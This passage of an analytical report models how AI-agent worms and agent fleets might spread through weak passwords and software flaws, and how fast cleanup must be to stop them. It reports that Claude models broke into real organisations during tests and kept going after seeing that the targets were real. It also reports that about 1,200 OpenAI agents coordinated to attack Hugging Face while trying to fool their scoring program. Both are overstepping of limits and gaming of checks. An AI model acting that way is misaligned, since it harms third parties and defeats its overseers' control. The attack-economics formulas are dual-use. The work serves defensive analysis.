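A second copy of the model needs 15 more devices, however. At 18 hours each, capturing them would take about 11 days, even if every attempt succeeded. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for a worm built on small models. A worm confined to devices like these would probably be at the slow end of that range or slower, although the calculation relies on a guess at the number of tokens per step. A worm that also captured ordinary computers would spread faster, because many of them can run a small model alone.

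Splitting a model across 15 devices also makes it fragile. Devices in the Hajime botnet each dropped out once or twice a day on average. If TV boxes did the same, a group of 15 would lose one every 48 to 96 minutes, which is enough time for only two to four steps. The model would then stop until another box took over the missing part. Android boxes may well stay connected longer than the routers and cameras in Hajime's botnet. A worm that takes days to double would need them to, because at Hajime's dropout rate it would lose devices faster than it could infect new ones.

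A model small enough to run on a single device avoids the waiting, but is much less capable. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that controls some of the lights at home. The compressed model took up 768 megabytes. Saxton gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was one informal trial with a model much smaller than any in Anthropic's tests, but an agent that makes such a mistake with three devices is unlikely to complete the dozens of steps needed to infect a new device.

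## What can many agents do in parallel without copying themselves?

An operator who wants to use AI agents against weak passwords doesn't need them to copy themselves. Paying for the computing and starting many agents at once avoids the transfers of model files and the slow borrowed hardware that held back the agents in the experiments. If M agents each try r machines a day and succeed on a share p of them, the number of takeovers after t days is

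M × r × p × t,

until the targets run out. To use round numbers, 1,000 agents that each try 20 machines a day and get into 5 percent of them take over 1,000 machines a day.

The captured machines do not search for new targets, so this is not an epidemic. The fleet takes 1,000 machines every day, and the total number taken rises in a straight line. It has no reproduction number and no threshold below which it dies out. If owners clean machines at the removal rate γ, the number the fleet holds at a time levels off at M × r × p / γ. That is 100,000 if owners clean one machine in a hundred each day, but only 500 to 1,000 if machines drop out once or twice a day, as those in the Hajime botnet did. In both cases the fleet keeps breaking into 1,000 machines a day for as long as somebody pays for it.

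The fleet leads at first, but a single self-replicating agent catches up after about 46 days if it doubles its numbers every three days, or after 17 weeks if it doubles once a week. Most of the fleet's lead comes from starting with 1,000 agents. If somebody released 1,000 copies of the self-replicating agent at once, the fleet would stay ahead for only about 11 days.

The operator's budget limits the fleet. In the example each agent takes one machine a day, so each machine costs as much as running an agent for a day. If that were $5, an invented figure, taking half a million machines, the most likely value of N, would cost $2.5 million. A fleet of 1,000 agents would need 500 days, and one twice as large would need half the time for the same total cost.

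### Why the success rate matters so much

These results depend heavily on p, and p depends on which machines the agents try. The table keeps the 20,000 attempts a day and the $5 price, but uses success rates from the surveys of exposed devices.

| Machines that the agents try | Share accepting a weak login | Takeovers a day | Cost per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any exposed device in Japan, 2025–2026 | 1 in 1,500 | 13 | $375 |
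| The round-number example | 5% | 1,000 | $5 |
| Models with a well-known factory password, 2010 | 13.8% | 2,760 | $1.80 |

An operator would be unlikely to pay $375 for a camera. A single camera infected with Mirai also probed about half a million addresses a day, 26 times as many as the whole fleet tries, though most of those addresses had no machine behind them. A fleet of agents is therefore worth its cost only if it gets into machines that a fixed program would miss, or does more with each machine it enters.

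### More than 600 firewalls in five weeks

The clearest real case of AI-assisted intrusion through weak passwords fits the second of these possibilities. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an intruder who got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. The intruder found management pages open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on those that required only a password. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the intruder used flaws in the firewalls' software.

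The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, so the intruder broke into an average of about 15 firewalls a day. Mirai infected 100 times as many devices in its first 20 hours as this whole campaign did. But a company firewall is worth much more to an intruder than the cameras Mirai infected, because its settings contain staff logins and a map of the network behind it. The intruder used these to enter internal networks, stole the complete login databases of several organisations and targeted their backup servers, as criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

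A human directed this campaign throughout. AWS attributes it to a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited skills, who used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write programs. In one instance, the intruder gave a model the layout of a victim's network, including working logins, and asked how to get into more of it. The AI-written programs appear to have tried the passwords, rather than an agent reasoning about each firewall. The case is therefore closer to malware written with AI than to an agent fleet.

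Amazon judged that an operation of this size would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible for the amount of software and the work inside the networks, but less plausible for the logins, because people have automated password guessing for decades. Even with the AI's help, attempts at anything beyond the simplest attacks mostly failed, and the intruder moved on from well-protected networks to easier ones.

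Nobody has published how many firewalls the intruder tried, so the success rate is unknown. The number of victims is also uncertain, but it is lower than the number of firewalls breached because some organisations owned several. Amazon learned so much because the intruder had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server, so a more careful intruder might not appear in any report.

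Other criminals have given agents more of the work. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a campaign against an estimated 62 organisations in which people approved the agents' actions. Such approval limits r because a person can check only so many requests a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations described, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

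One group in Anthropic's report broke into a software provider and then spent about 34 hours collecting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let the holder use an account without its password. The tokens belonged to more than 40 organisations, and agents did nearly all the work. In another case, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal's team of agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Nobody knows how many machines the credentials in either case would open. But both cases show a weakness of the fleet formula, which assumes that a successful attempt yields one machine. Breaking into a company that holds other companies' logins can yield thousands of accounts.

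### Claude's break-ins during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models used basic methods, including weak passwords and services that required no login, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. In August, Anthropic's researchers found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January.

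In each test, Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Nobody told the models to attack real organisations, but people had told them to break into something, had not specified which systems were off limits, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models.

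The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each by a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours. One agent, running an unreleased research model, could not reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 others and eventually broke into one company's application. This suggests how much searching an agent may do for one success, but one in 9,000 is not a value for p, because scanning a machine involves much less than trying to log in to it.

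Four of the seven runs were repeats of the same test, and Anthropic reports that all four attacked the same company, whose name matched that of the fictional target. The fleet formula, M × r × p × t, would count four successes as four takeovers, but here there was only one victim. Agents running the same model on the same task are likely to make similar choices, so an uncoordinated fleet may take over far fewer separate machines than the formula implies.

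In the incident with Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, the agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, so the agent did not have to find them. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Neither r nor p describes this kind of attack, and the incident provides no evidence about guessing passwords.

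In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, since the models had kept describing the internet as a simulation. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic's researchers restarted that run from earlier points, it usually continued the attack. An operator therefore can't count on agents to stop a fleet's mistakes.

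It is unclear how many passwords the agents tried, or what share of their attempts succeeded. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts did not involve break-in attempts, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The evaluator METR is investigating all four incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, which suggests that organisations with weak passwords sometimes also have weak monitoring.

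### How 1,200 agents worked together

OpenAI's agents provide evidence about much larger groups, though not about passwords. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that one agent had set up in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

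Many of them had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

Use of the board spread somewhat like an infection. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and newcomers kept finding it. But these agents were already running, and joining didn't create new ones. Whoever starts the agents sets the size of a fleet, even when the agents organise themselves. The number of participants rose when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July.

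Coordination can reduce the duplication seen in Anthropic's tests. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], became the main organiser and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts," it reasoned. Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own chances to gain information for the others. According to METR, the agents together reached intermediate goals that none could have reached alone.

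The value of p in the fleet formula can therefore change. If one agent works out how to get into a type of machine and tells the rest, their success rate on that type rises at once. But coordination also directed 700 agents at a single company. A fleet that concentrates like this may get into better-protected targets while taking over fewer machines in total. It is hard to say which effect would be larger for weak passwords, though an agent needs little help to get into a device that accepts its factory login.

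Humans started the agents and gave them their tasks, but did not order the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know it was happening. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents that criminals can rent may therefore be less persistent or less able to organise.

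METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators' data also missed a small part of the communication.

### When somebody else pays for the model

The operator's budget no longer firmly limits the agents if they run on stolen computing. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec described an agent that looks for AI models left open to the internet and uses them to plan further attacks. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, explains that this practice, called LLMjacking, makes the model's owner pay, hides the operators and protects them from having their accounts closed.

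Many of these models had no password, which is another form of weak credentials. Symantec's researchers caught the agent with a decoy that posed as an unprotected model. The operators took the decoy for a working model and sent it their full instructions to scan for targets, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners.

People wrote the instructions and supplied about 74 tools, but the model was to choose up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. In the laboratory test where a worm spread among 33 machines, an agent needed dozens of steps per target. At 50 steps per target, 100,000 steps would cover about 2,000 targets. If 5 percent of the attempts succeeded, as in the earlier example, that would mean 100 takeovers.

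If people start each agent by hand, hijacking models lowers the cost, but the total still rises linearly. If every hijacked model automatically ran another agent that hijacked further models, M would grow with the number of takeovers, and growth would be exponential even though no agent copied a model's weights. N would then be the number of exposed models that could run such an agent, which is probably far smaller than the number of cameras and routers with weak passwords.

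There is no evidence that the agent reached this stage. The decoy did not run the attackers' tools (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*), so the captured instructions show only what the operators wanted. Nobody has reported how many models they hijacked or machines they took over. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but these totals include all its visitors, and one operator can use many addresses.

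### What authorities report about the number of attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is about software, originally written to test an organisation's defences, that lets agents carry out attacks. Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

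The NCSC says these agents work faster than human attackers, which raises r in the fleet formula. It says they also search exhaustively and learn from failures, which should raise p, and are cheap to run, so an operator can afford a larger M. It adds that none of the weaknesses used are new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

Martin gives no number of attacks, so the size of the "marked rise" is unclear. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of newly discovered software flaws. Both reports could be right if attackers are using agents mainly on old weaknesses,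 or in place of earlier methods, in which case AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total hardly changed.

The NCSC describes the agents as noisy, or easy for defenders to detect, so they may make up a larger share of reported attacks than of all attacks. But Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers moving to teams of autonomous agents, so the British rise is unlikely to be only an effect of better reporting. Neither the NCSC nor Google has published the share of these attacks that began with a weak password. Estimating p for a real fleet would require that share and the number of machines the agents tried.

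## Which assumptions fail when the attacker can adapt?

The classic models assume that a worm treats every machine the same way, at a constant rate, from the first infection to the last. Code Red came close to that. An agent can change its approach, learn during an outbreak and spend hours on a single target. Most of the models' assumptions then fail, some causing the models to overestimate the agent's spread and others causing them to underestimate it.

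### The number of targets can grow

In the models, N depends on the worm's code, because the worm can infect only machines with the weakness that its code uses. An agent that can't log in to a machine may look for a flaw in that machine's software, so its N also includes machines with strong passwords but some other weakness. If the agent searches for machines at random, a larger N also raises β.

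The botnets Mirai and Hajime each at least doubled in size after their operators added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, though the gain lasted only weeks. Longer password lists had added almost nothing to Mirai's size, so an agent would probably gain more from finding other weaknesses than from guessing passwords better.

Guan and colleagues tested whether their worm could use new flaws without people adding the exploits. They used three machines whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given public advisories to read, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Two of the three flaws only give administrator rights to someone who is already on the machine, so they don't increase N, the number of machines a stranger can enter. The third, in the notebook software Marimo, does let a stranger in over the network, and the worm succeeded in 13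 of 27 attempts on it. N could therefore rise during an outbreak when somebody publishes a flaw, which the classic worm models don't allow for.

### Easy machines fall first

A single β treats all targets as equally hard. In the 33-machine experiment, the worm succeeded in 44 percent of its attempts. Averaging the success rates of individual machines instead gives 52 percent for known software flaws and 55 percent for general weaknesses such as default logins. The per-machine averages are higher because the worm took the easy machines in a few tries but failed repeatedly on the hard ones.

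For example, suppose a worm succeeds 80 percent of the time on half of the machines and 10 percent of the time on the rest, so that 45 percent of first attempts succeed. Someone who applied the 45 percent rate to every machine would expect the worm to have infected 95 percent of them after five attempts on each. It would actually have infected 70 percent, and would need about 20 attempts on each to reach 94 percent. A forecast based on early growth therefore overestimates how fast the worm spreads, while a forecast that assumes machines are safe if they survive the first attempt underestimates how many it eventually infects.

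In two thirds of the failed break-ins, the worm had recognised the weakness but made a mistake in carrying out the attack, which another copy might avoid. Repeated attempts help less with passwords, because a device that rejects all the common passwords once will reject them again.

Differences between machines can also let a worm spread where it would otherwise die out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with two classes of AI agent. Within each class, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so neither class could sustain an outbreak alone. But the classes also infect each other, which brings the combined reproduction number to 1.092. Isolating the agents and stopping infections from persisting lowers it to 0.381. The inputs are invented, but the same could happen with cameras and office computers if an agent could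 infect both and a fixed program could infect only one.

### Copies share what they find

In the classic models, the result of one attempt doesn't affect the worm's chances on the next. But Guan and colleagues' worm kept the passwords it found in a shared store, and it needed passwords from other machines to enter at least three of its targets.

Infections should therefore cluster inside companies that reuse passwords, where β may be far above its average until the worm has used every password it found. This could greatly increase the number of machines infected per break-in. It should add little to the spread among home devices with different owners, because one family's camera seldom stores the login for another's.

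Copies of an agent also make the same mistakes and can interfere with each other, so a hundred copies may achieve much less than a hundred times what one does. Four runs of Claude on the same test all attacked the same company. In the 33-machine network, some attempts failed because the target service had stopped responding, probably after an earlier copy's attempt.

Forecasts are less certain when the attacker can adapt. When Zou and colleagues simulated a worm 100 times, the outbreaks were almost identical, because luck averaged out over a huge number of independent attempts. Luck doesn't average out in the same way if a single discovery helps every copy of an agent at once, or if every copy has the same blind spot.

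### Each target takes much longer

Mirai needed seconds to try a few logins. Guan and colleagues' agent made hundreds of calls to its model for each target, and their worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, all of which were vulnerable. If the number of infected machines grew exponentially from one, it doubled about every 30 hours.

A higher success rate can't make up for a delay this long, because the rate can't exceed 100 percent. A copy of Guan and colleagues' worm made less than one attempt a day, so its β would have stayed below one even if every attempt had succeeded.

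Other agents have worked faster. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and one chain of three took 2 hours 41 minutes, or 54 minutes per machine. At that pace, and with the 33 percent success rate of the model in the chain, each copy would produce about nine more a day. A device infected with Mirai would have infected about ten others a day if half a million devices on the internet had been susceptible.

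But the researchers gave the agent the address of each target, and every target had an easy flaw. They think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this. On the open internet, an agent would spend most of its time on devices it can't log in to. If one exposed device in 1,500 accepts a weak password, as in Japan, an agent that spent one minute on each device would get into about one a day. At 54 minutes each, it would get into one every eight weeks. Devices in the Hajime botnet dropped out once or twice a day, and at that rate the worm would die out at either speed.

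These figures are for an agent that reasons about every device. The intruder who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls apparently used ordinary programs to try the passwords, so model calls would not have limited that search.

Palisade Research's success rates leave out the runs in which a model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 19 to 7 percent. The refusals were inconsistent, so they might slow a worm but are unlikely to stop one.

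### Few machines can run the model

Guan and colleagues' model needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. They estimate from Nvidia's accounts that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre processors in four years, most with enough memory. That is 30 to 40 times the most likely value of N, but only a small share can be open to a password-guessing worm. Even if all were exposed to the internet, and one in 1,500 accepted a weak login, a worm could take over only 10,000 to 13,000. Palisade Research likewise considers suitable processors rare among internet-facing servers.

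Copies of the agent on cameras and routers can send their requests to a captured processor, but they have to share it. In Guan and colleagues' tests, one processor could answer about three to six requests at a time. Thirty processors served 15 runs at once, and each run made roughly 53 to 64 attempts in a week. That is an average of about four attempts a day per processor, although some processors may have been idle part of the time.

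At that rate, 10,000 captured processors would support about 40,000 attempts a day. If the worm also held 500,000 cameras, each infected machine would average less than one attempt every 12 days. More cameras would lower that average without increasing the total. β would fall as the worm grew, even with most targets still uninfected, much as Slammer's copies slowed down when they had to share connections. Growth would eventually depend on how quickly the worm captured processors.

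Sharing processors also changes the removal rate. An owner who cleans a camera infected with Mirai removes one device from the botnet, but an owner who cleans a captured processor stops every copy that relied on it, except those that can reach another processor.

This scarcity may not last. Palisade Research expects more machines to be able to run a worm's model as models shrink and companies install more processors. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* reports Anthropic's warning about smart TVs and household appliances. But a model running across a group of TV boxes is extremely slow, so smaller models would let more machines run a worm's model sooner than they would make it faster.

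### A higher ceiling reached later

Adaptation thus tends to raise N and lower β, and the two changes have different effects. The table compares two invented worms in the SIS model, a fixed program and an agent that can enter three times as many machines but infects them at a tenth of the rate.

| | Fixed program | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible machines (N) | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Infections per infected machine per day (β) | 2 | 0.2 |
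| Time from one machine to half of N, without cleaning | 6.6 days | 71 days |
| Resting level if γ is 0.1 per day | 475,000 | 750,000 |
| Resting level if γ is 0.5 per day | 375,000 | 0 |

Without cleaning, the agent overtakes the fixed program after about 68 days and ends with three times as many machines. When owners clean at a rate of a tenth per day, the agent still ends with more. At half per day, the agent dies out, while the fixed program keeps three quarters of its targets. A larger N therefore helps a worm little if owners remove it faster than it spreads.

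The delay also gives defenders time to respond. After ten days without cleaning, the agent in the table holds about seven machines, while the fixed program holds nearly all of its 500,000. Guan and colleagues say their own worm's slowness also gives defenders time, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models and processors improve. Palisade Research is more pessimistic, comparing its replication time of 30 to 60 minutes with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to Mandiant's 2024 report. The comparison is fair for a worm that already has a supply of reachable targets, such as one inside a large data centre, but less convincing for the open internet, where searching for targets would take most of the time.

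### What AgentWorm's projection shows

*AgentWorm* is the most explicit attempt to apply an epidemic model to AI agents. It studies malicious instructions that pass between agents built with OpenClaw. An infected agent gets another to save the instructions in its settings, and the second agent passes them on. The researchers measured how often this worked in 2,250 trials with five AI models. They used an SIS model to project the spread through 40,000 agents, assuming that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle.

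| | Most resistant model (Kimi-K2.5) | Least resistant model (Minimax-M2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 40% | 84% |
| Five contacts × success rate | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Infection rate ÷ removal rate, with 5% cleaned per cycle | 21 | 32 |
| Resting level with 5% cleaned per cycle | 95% | 97% |
| Resting level with 50% cleaned per cycle | 37% | 58% |

The paper uses "R0" for both the second and the third row, but only the third has the usual meaning, β divided by γ. The second is the number of new infections per cycle and ignores cleaning, so the paper's claim that any value above 1 guarantees an outbreak is wrong. In the paper's model, if operators cleaned 75 percent of infected agents per cycle, the second-row value would have to exceed 3 for an outbreak, and an infection at 2.0 would die out.

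The paper also gives inconsistent estimates of how long near-total infection of the least resistant population would take: about five interaction cycles in one place and seven or eight in another. Starting from one infected agent, the model gives only about 7 percent infection after five cycles, so the later figure is correct. Neither figure can be compared with Mirai's spread in hours without knowing how long a cycle lasts.

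The model's network is homogeneous, meaning every agent has the same number of contacts and may meet any other. Real agents talk in particular channels, where they keep meeting the same agents. This would probably slow the spread, as Kephart and White found for local networks, but a few very busy channels could act as hubs and speed it up.

The paper assumes five contacts per cycle, which it calls conservative. With the average success rate of 63 percent and half of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the formula gives a resting level of 51 percent for five contacts and 15 percent for two, while with one contact the infection dies out.

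Each curve also assumes that all 40,000 agents run the same AI model. This may be more realistic than it seems, since *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* found that 12 of 15 academic trading systems used models from the GPT-4 family.

The laboratory success rates have errors in both directions. They allow up to three attempts on each target. The first attempt succeeded against the most resistant model only 22 percent of the time, and using that rate lowers the resting level from 37 to 7 percent when operators clean half of the agents per cycle. But the rates count an attack as a success only if the agent also carries out a harmful command, and some agents refused the command but still passed the instructions on. With the most resistant model, the agent spread the instructions in 55 percent of trials, which would raise the resting level to 48 percent.

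The success rate can also fall from one copy to the next, whereas the SIS model gives every copy the same β. When agents passed the instructions on in their own words, the wording became vaguer, and chains ended after three steps on average. The researchers expect slower spread in real use, partly because people in the same channels may notice and intervene.

One protective setting, which runs an agent's tools in an isolated environment, reduced the success rate to zero. None of the 82 readable configuration files the team found on the code-sharing site GitHub had it switched on. This suggests that most of the 40,000 agents could be vulnerable, although published files are not a random sample.

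None of these numbers apply to passwords. Retries raised the success rates because an AI model's answers vary, so an agent that refuses an instruction once may accept it on the second or third attempt. Retrying the same password on a login produces the same result every time. AgentWorm's targets are also in the channel already, while a password worm has to find its own. If one exposed device in 1,500 lets the worm in, it would have to try 3,000 to 6,300 devices per cycle to match the 2.0 to 4.2 new infections in the table.

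The removal rates differ too. A single restart removed Mirai, but the malicious instructions were still in the agent's settings after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. The 5 and 50 percent cleaning rates are assumptions, so they aren't evidence of how quickly owners would clean devices.

### Does patching still protect against an adaptive worm?

News reports often treated Guan and colleagues' worm as a sign that patching no longer protects machines. Page (2026) expressed that view in the headline, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, but noted that some experts saw no reason to panic. Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman (2026), for *A new AI-powered computer worm*, that such a worm can attack a machine with "any bug that it can find". Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, expects organisations that patch at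 human speed to fall behind.

Patching can stop an outbreak without making every machine safe, though McGraw is right that a single patch no longer protects a machine with another weakness the agent can use. Suppose 600 machines in a network have an unpatched flaw and 300 have a weak password, including 100 with both. A worm that can use either has 800 targets. Patching the flaw on every machine leaves the 300 with weak passwords. For a worm that searches at random, β falls in the same proportion, so an R0 of 2 drops to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. An agent that could usually find a third way in would weaken this protection. How often that happens is unknown, because Guan and colleagues measured whether the worm used the planted weaknesses, not whether it found another after someone had fixed one.

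Other security specialists doubt that the laboratory result would carry over to real companies. Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet says in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools make spreading harder in real company networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that monitoring and login barriers could change the outcome dramatically. Guan and colleagues accept part of this criticism, calling their network a worst case because every machine could reach every other, whereas many companies divide their networks into segments.

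Messiness can also help the attacker. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security, also quoted by TechTarget, warns that large companies accumulate old systems, exceptions to their own rules and devices that nobody manages. These raise N, while the barriers that Horwitz and O'Reilly describe mainly lower β. The evidence for a lower β is stronger, because the experiments were slow even with most defences left out, whereas nobody has measured how much N would grow in a real company.

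In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less new than it seems. That is largely true for a camera that still has its factory login, which Mirai could break into in 2016 and an agent could break into now. The threat does change for owners who have chosen a strong password, because an agent might still get in through a flaw in the camera's software.

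## How quickly are weak passwords and infected machines fixed?

A worm that takes days to infect each new machine can survive only if its copies last for days. How long they last depends on device owners and network operators. They can clean infected machines, which raises the removal rate γ, or fix the weakness that let the worm in, which shrinks N. Restarting a device infected with Mirai removes the malware, but the device can be infected again if it still has its factory password. Changing only the password doesn't stop a copy that is already running.

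During a fast outbreak, cleaning a machine without fixing the flaw that let the worm in achieves little. On 19 July 2001, Code Red tried so many addresses that it infected many servers while their owners were installing the patch, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) in *Code-Red: a case study on the spread and victims of an Internet worm*.

### How fast clean-up has to be

An outbreak dies out if R0 is below 1, meaning the average infected machine infects fewer than one other before it stops spreading the worm. While nobody is removing machines, the infection rate β equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time. The outbreak therefore dies out if the average infection lasts less than 1/β, or about 1.44 times that doubling time.

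If a worm doubled every 75 minutes, the published figure for Mirai, owners would have to clean infected machines within about 1.8 hours on average to stop it from growing. If it doubled every three days, an illustrative figure in line with Anthropic's expectation of "days", they would have about 4.3 days.

Both results assume that the doubling time was measured before any devices were removed. If devices were already dropping out during the measurement, the worm's infection rate was higher than its growth rate. Suppose a worm doubled every three days while each device dropped out once a day on average. Its β would be 1.23 per day, and it would stop spreading only if the average infection lasted less than 20 hours.

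A few neglected machines can keep the average cleanup time high. If owners cleaned nine out of ten machines after one day and the tenth after 40 days, the average would be 4.9 days, and a worm with a three-day doubling time would survive.

Fixing passwords can make up for slow cleaning. If infections last a week on average, the worm that doubles every three days has an R0 of 1.6. If it picks addresses at random, changing the passwords on 38 percent of the susceptible machines would lower R0 to 1.

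### How owners patched after Code Red

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw Code Red exploited on 26 June 2001, more than three weeks before the worm's big outbreak. From 24 July to 28 August, Moore, Shannon and Brown tested 10,000 machines a day, chosen at random from the 359,000 that the worm had infected. In the last week of July, the share with the patch rose by an average of only 1.5 percent a day, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would return on 1 August. After it returned, the share rose from 32 to 64 percent.

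This pattern supports the assumption in Zou and colleagues' two-factor model that owners protect their machines in response to infections. Warnings alone had much less effect. Even after the second outbreak, more than a third of the machines were still vulnerable, although all of them had been infected before.

The survey also helps settle how many targets were left in August. If owners had patched 32 percent of the machines by 1 August, 68 percent were still open to infection, which is closer to the 77 percent suggested by the August peak than to Staniford's estimate of less than half.

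By 14 August, owners had patched 66 percent of the infected machines in Britain and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in Korea and 13 percent in China. These percentages exclude machines that did not respond, some of which may have gone offline or changed address.

Many owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. Active infections rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. The researchers suspected that many of the machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running web server software. Owners of cameras and routers are in a similar position today, since few think of these devices as computers that accept logins.

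### A clean-up trial with Mirai

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested ways of getting Mirai off people's devices. Working with a European internet provider that had several million customers, they randomly divided 123 customers with Mirai infections into three groups between November 2017 and April 2018. The provider put one group in a "walled garden", a quarantine that gave access to only 41 websites and showed instructions for dealing with the infection. It emailed the instructions to another group and told the third nothing for two weeks.

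| Customers | Number | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Told nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, told nothing | 62 | 55–58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, while email had no measurable effect. More surprisingly, customers who heard nothing also had a high clean-up rate. Restarts explain part of it, and 37 percent of the infections in that group disappeared within an hour. Infections lasted longer among the business customers, a separate comparison group outside the randomised trial, perhaps because businesses tend to leave their equipment running.

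Restarts alone can't explain the result, because the researchers counted a device as clean only if it stayed out of their data for another 21 days. In their laboratory, they infected seven vulnerable devices, restarted them and put them back on the internet. Mirai reinfected six of them, with average times ranging from 2 to 47 minutes. But of 97 customers the provider had quarantined earlier, only five showed signs of infection again in the next five months.

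Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for this. Of the 60 interviewed customers who remembered reading the warning, 22 said they had changed a password and 22 said they had disconnected a device. About a third of the quarantined customers told the provider they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. None of this explains why devices also stayed clean when their owners had heard nothing. Some devices may have been exposed to the internet only briefly, such as a storage device taken to a friend's house.

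The SIS model seems right for a device that keeps its password, but most of the devices in this trial apparently became unreachable or secure for at least several weeks, as the SIR model assumes. This evidence comes from one provider, so N may not shrink this quickly everywhere.

The threshold depends on the average time infected, not the median. The published results imply that, over the first 14 days, devices spent an average of about five and a half days infected if the owner was not notified, and about three days if the provider quarantined the customer. These estimates leave out any time infected before the provider detected the infection or after day 14, which lowers them, but they also count a restart followed by a quick reinfection as one long infection, which raises them.

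Quarantine would therefore bring the average infection time below 4.3 days, the threshold for stopping a worm that doubles every three days, unless the 8 percent of devices still infected after two weeks stayed infected for about another 17 days on average. It may work better than the clean-up times suggest, because a quarantined device cannot infect strangers' devices even while the malware is still running. However, the provider can quarantine only the customers it knows are infected. On a typical day, the infection reports it received listed only about a tenth of the infected customers in the researchers' own data.

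### Two botnets that outlived their operators

An infection can last much longer if it survives a restart, as Conficker did. This worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 through a flaw Microsoft had just patched, and a later version also used weak passwords on shared folders. It switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs. In 2009, a group of companies and researchers took control of most of the web domains that infected machines contacted for instructions. The attackers soon abandoned the botnet, but the machines kept contacting those domains, so the machines could be counted for years.

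In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used these records to estimate how fast the infection declined in 62 countries. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 0.9 percent a week, or 37 percent a year. After six years, nearly a million machines still had the worm.

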